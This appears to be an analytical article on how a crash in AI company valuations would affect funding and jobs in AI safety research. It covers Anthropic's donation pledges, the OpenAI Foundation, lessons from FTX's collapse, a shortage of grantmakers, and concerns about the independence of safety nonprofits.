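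Canelakes cites TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company will add about $53 billion, both at $95 a share. The company would therefore give about 2.3 shares for each one pledged, which implies that roughly two thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the better match. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, though the final amount depends on whether employees follow through.

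Anthropic pays the match in shares, so a shortage of cash would not by itself force the company to stop. Its shareholders bear the cost, since each new share dilutes their holdings. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic has already shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for charity.

The third source of funding is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company wholly owns and has given 846.8 million shares. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the valuation rises by 50 percent over a baseline, which is reportedly the listing price. If the share price rose to $124.50, the fund could therefore grow from $70 billion to nearly $150 billion, because both the price and the number of shares would increase.

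| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value after a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,361 million | $113 billion | $34 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $21 billion |
| Company match | about 558 million | $46 billion | $14 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 million | $20 billion | $6 billion |

Very little of this was cash by early December. The lock-up stops most employees from selling or giving away the bulk of their shares until next spring. An adviser to donors, relying partly on private information, estimated that employees' donor-advised funds would receive about $250 million in cash from the tender offer that opened in February 2026. A cap on sales limited the sum. The adviser thought that about 99 percent of the shares meant for such funds were still only pledged.

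Not all of the money will go to AI safety. According to UA.News, TechCrunch interviewed staff and institutions and expects much of the employees' money to go to safety research and to organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good, including malaria and animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers. The company has also promised $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. These programs would have few suitable jobs for a laid-off safety researcher.

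### OpenAI's foundation and the companies' own grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds about 26 percent of the company. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $220 billion. The foundation owns its shares outright, so no donor can withdraw them, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so the foundation can raise cash only by selling shares to private buyers.

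In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against harm from AI. If its stake lost 70 percent of its value, it would still be worth about $66 billion, more than twice the promised amount. The foundation's decisions about when and where to give would therefore affect safety research more than the share price would, as would those of Anthropic's founders.

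AI companies also give cash directly to universities and nonprofits. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very advanced AI. Academic groups and nonprofits could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Five months later OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, the team behind the program. A grant program can lose its main supporters inside a company even while the company is growing rapidly. In a slump, grants would also compete with salaries and computing power for the same budget. A university can usually keep a grant it has already received, but it may not get another.

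The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, combines public, philanthropic and company money. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian government and the foundation Schmidt Sciences have also supported the project, but the published totals do not list every contribution separately. Government backing makes the project's funding safer than that of a company's own program, but a slump might still leave the institute looking for new partners for a later round.

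### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business, had opened that February with the goal of giving away at least $100 million within the year. By September it had committed about $160 million in grants and investments for AI safety and other causes. On November 10 its whole staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

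After FTX failed, some people never received grants they had been promised, and others worried about having to return money they had already spent. US bankruptcy law lets the people managing a failed company try to recover gifts it made in the two years before it failed, and sometimes earlier ones, if the company was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, METR's original home, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's managers went to court to get records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

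Nobody seems to have counted the people who changed jobs because of FTX money. One person who remembers the period said many people left well-paid work to start safety organizations, then found a few months later that funding had dropped back to its earlier level and more people were competing for it. That person guessed that the number who made costly career decisions they later regretted might be in the hundreds.

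Other donors could not easily replace the FTX money. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out a stricter standard. Even a nonprofit that FTX had never funded could therefore find it harder to raise money. At least two of the Future Fund's staff later went to labs, Leopold Aschenbrenner to OpenAI's Superalignment team and Avital Balwit to Anthropic. If the labs had also been cutting staff, former Future Fund staff would have had fewer places to go.

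Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at SecureBio that watches for new pandemics, thinks donations from Anthropic staff would be safer than FTX's grants were. He told Transformer that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would reclaim the donations, as happened with FTX's grants, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. He is right about money a charity has already received, except perhaps in the rare case where the donor was insolvent when making the gift. His argument doesn't apply to money that hasn't arrived. A nonprofit that hires ten people this winter because it expects donations in May is taking a risk much like the one FTX's grantees took.

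### Would a crash be bad for AI safety?

In 2024, Todd warned that AI valuations could fall sharply. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen by half or more in 2018 and 2022. From option prices, he estimated about a 15 percent chance that they would fall by more than 50 percent within a year. One reader got 5 percent from the option's delta, a measure of how far its price moves with the share. But delta understates the chance of a large fall in a volatile share, so Todd's figure was probably closer. He wasn't predicting that AI would fail, since about half of his own stock market investments were in AI companies.

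Todd expected a crash to reduce funding for safety organizations because many of their donors owned AI shares. The donors' other investments would probably fall at the same time, and some donors might lose half their capital. He thought the shortage of money would probably be less severe than the one after FTX collapsed. He also expected people who had warned about powerful AI to look like alarmists for a few years, which would make new regulation harder to pass. Canceled projects and public ridicule would then damage morale.

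Some people who want governments to restrict AI see a crash as an opportunity, because less investment would slow progress and leave more time to prepare. One version of this argument is that they should own assets that gain value when AI shares fall, so that they have money to spend when a crash comes. Organizations that want restrictions may also have less AI money to lose. According to Transformer, Anthropic staff are unlikely to give much to MIRI or to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

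Whether a crash would help these campaigns depends largely on how politicians react. They might be more willing to regulate an industry that had just lost investors a lot of money, as they were after the 2008 financial crisis, or they might conclude that AI was overhyped and turn to other problems. Either way, there would be few new jobs for technical researchers from labs, because campaigns mostly need organizers and lobbyists.

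Donors disagree about whether to keep AI shares. One side favors mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when a donor's cause most needs money. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and the shares rise, so safety donors have more to spend. A crash caused by slower progress would leave the field with less money but also more time.

The other side argues that safety donors as a group already own too much Anthropic stock. When the stock falls, they all become poorer at once and good projects go unfunded, so an extra dollar does the most good then. On this view, a donor should sell as soon as the rules allow and buy something else.

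People who favor mission hedging, and so would keep their AI shares, disagree with those who would sell early about why the shares would crash. If the cause is slower progress in AI, mission hedging works as intended, because donors lose money when safety work is less urgent. But if the cause is high interest rates, or a rival that takes Anthropic's customers, AI keeps advancing while safety donors lose money. The case for selling early looks stronger for researchers hoping to move to nonprofits, because they would need salaries in the same year that the shares were down.

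### How many jobs a crash could cost

Suppose donors now give $200 million a year for independent safety work. Half comes from varied fortunes that include some AI shares, and it falls by 30 percent, the size of Open Philanthropy's cut in 2022. A quarter comes from people whose wealth is mostly in AI companies, and it falls by 70 percent. The last quarter is cash donors have already set aside. These figures are assumptions, because no public accounts divide the field's income this way.

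| Source of money | Before | Fall | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied fortunes with some AI shares | $100 million | 30% | $70 million |
| Fortunes mostly in AI companies | $50 million | 70% | $15 million |
| Cash already set aside | $50 million | 0% | $50 million |
| Total | $200 million | 32.5% | $135 million |

If a post costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, the missing $65 million would have paid for about 217 people. That is more than the roughly 130 posts that all employers outside the labs would add in a year at the field's recent growth rate. At $700,000 a post, the rough figure used earlier for METR, the loss would be 93 posts, and at $200,000 it would be 325. Organizations with lower salaries could therefore lose more people for the same fall in donations.

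The loss would not come all at once, because many grants last several years. Suppose every grant lasts three years and a third of them come up for renewal each year. Donors honor the existing grants but renew at the lower level:

| Year after the crash | Income | Missing income | Posts it would have paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $178 million | $22 million | 72 |
| 2 | $157 million | $43 million | 144 |
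| 3 | $135 million | $65 million | 217 |

Reserves would delay the cuts further. If nonprofits together had $100 million in reserve, enough for six months of spending, they could cover the $65 million shortfall in the first two years and keep everyone employed until about halfway through the third. Without multi-year grants, the same reserves would last about 18 months. These totals assume that the organizations that lose funding are the ones with reserves. One organization might have three years of reserves while another, with a single donor and two months of cash, might close within months.

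These buffers protect current staff most. When donations fall, a careful director will stop hiring long before laying anyone off, so the 130 or so new posts a year could disappear within weeks of a crash. Someone laid off by a lab in the first month might find every safety nonprofit fully staffed and none hiring.

The calculation may still be too pessimistic, because it leaves out most of the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged but not yet given. Their pledges and the company match come to about 800 million shares, which would be worth about $20 billion even after a 70 percent fall. If 1 percent of that went to safety research each year, it would add almost $200 million, as much as the whole field receives in this example, so donations could rise during a crash.

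That would require people who had just lost most of their paper wealth to keep donating. Some would, since many Anthropic employees joined out of concern about AI and would still be rich. Others would wait for the price to recover, as they might before leaving for a nonprofit. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy. He expected Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually, but that could be too late for someone who loses a job in 2027.

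Nonprofits can reduce the risk by asking for cash before they need it. In December 2025 Kaufman urged donors who shared his aims to give before the Anthropic money arrived. If a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, another $100,000 adds 10 percent to its budget now but only 1 percent next year. He had in mind organizations that needed to prepare to grow, but an early gift is just as useful if the expected $10 million never comes.

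### Too few people to give the money away

Funders also need people who can judge whether a project is worth funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late November 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had six people working on AI.

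Coefficient's technical grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million as its team tripled in size. The same grantmaker says the quality of the grants stayed about the same. If so, the smaller team had been leaving good projects unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. He may be too generous in judging his own organization's grants, but a former colleague, Tyler John, also remembers good proposals being rejected or waiting too long.

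Three investigators for $140 million is about $47 million each. At that rate, another $200 million a year from Anthropic staff would take only four or five more people. Fixing the shortage is harder than that, because a large grant to an established organization can take little more work than a small one, whereas six researchers who had just left a lab to start something new would need closer attention. If 50 such groups applied in one winter, they could wait months for an answer, and founders without savings might take other jobs in the meantime.

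Donors who can't find good advice often leave their money in a donor-advised fund, which has no legal deadline for making grants. US donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and in a typical year over a third of the accounts make no grants. If a fund keeps donated shares instead of selling them, a crash can wipe out much of the gift's value before any of it is spent.

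Former lab researchers could also work as grantmakers. Someone who has spent five years studying AI control knows which groups do careful work and could assess proposals without leading a team or having access to unreleased models. Jake Mendel of Coefficient has said that even junior grantmakers can influence its technical strategy, because the organization has had too little time to develop one. Coefficient has also said it struggles to hire qualified senior people. A slump at the labs might fill those posts, but the people who took them would be unavailable to nonprofits that need experienced supervisors.

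### Whether AI money compromises independence

Many safety nonprofits exist partly to criticize AI companies or check their claims, which is harder to do well if the companies' shareholders fund the work. People who own shares in a lab may prefer to support research that makes its products safer rather than campaigns that would slow it down. Even if they give no orders, a director who hopes for a donation next year may drop a project that criticizes the lab.

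Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has publicly accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by declining to fund her organization. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, since funders turn down most applicants and Coefficient may doubt that her campaigns work. But Coefficient and Anthropic have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

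Anthropic bars reviewers from owning its shares, but a reviewer could still get half its budget from people who own them. Karnofsky, who led work on the company's safety policy, has noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

Organizations differ in what money they accept from AI companies and their staff. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, accepts money from large labs. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research nonprofit FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

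METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. This rule does more to protect its judgment than its funding, because a donor who doesn't work at a lab can still have most of their wealth in AI shares and give less after a crash. The rule also excludes part of what may soon be the field's largest source of funding. METR can do without that money because it is famous and has other donors. A new nonprofit with six former Anthropic researchers might only be able to ask for money from their old colleagues, who know their work best.

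The main argument for taking the AI industry's money is that nobody else offers enough. Governments fund some safety research, but few philanthropists without ties to technology have shown interest. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is risky. He would still be very enthusiastic about Anthropic employees spending their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than they understand distant charities.

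Several hundred new donors might also make the field less dependent on one organization's opinions. Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. It has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal safety projects Good Ventures funds. For example, individuals can support lobbying, which the law makes difficult for a private foundation. The benefit would be much smaller if the new donors all followed Coefficient's advice or all shared the outlook common at Anthropic.

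How donors pay also affects a nonprofit's independence. A nonprofit that receives a three-year grant in yearly installments has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, and it could lose the later payments if the donor's shares crash. If the donor pays the full amount in cash at the start, it can't withhold any of the grant later, and a fall in the share price doesn't affect the salaries the grant covers.
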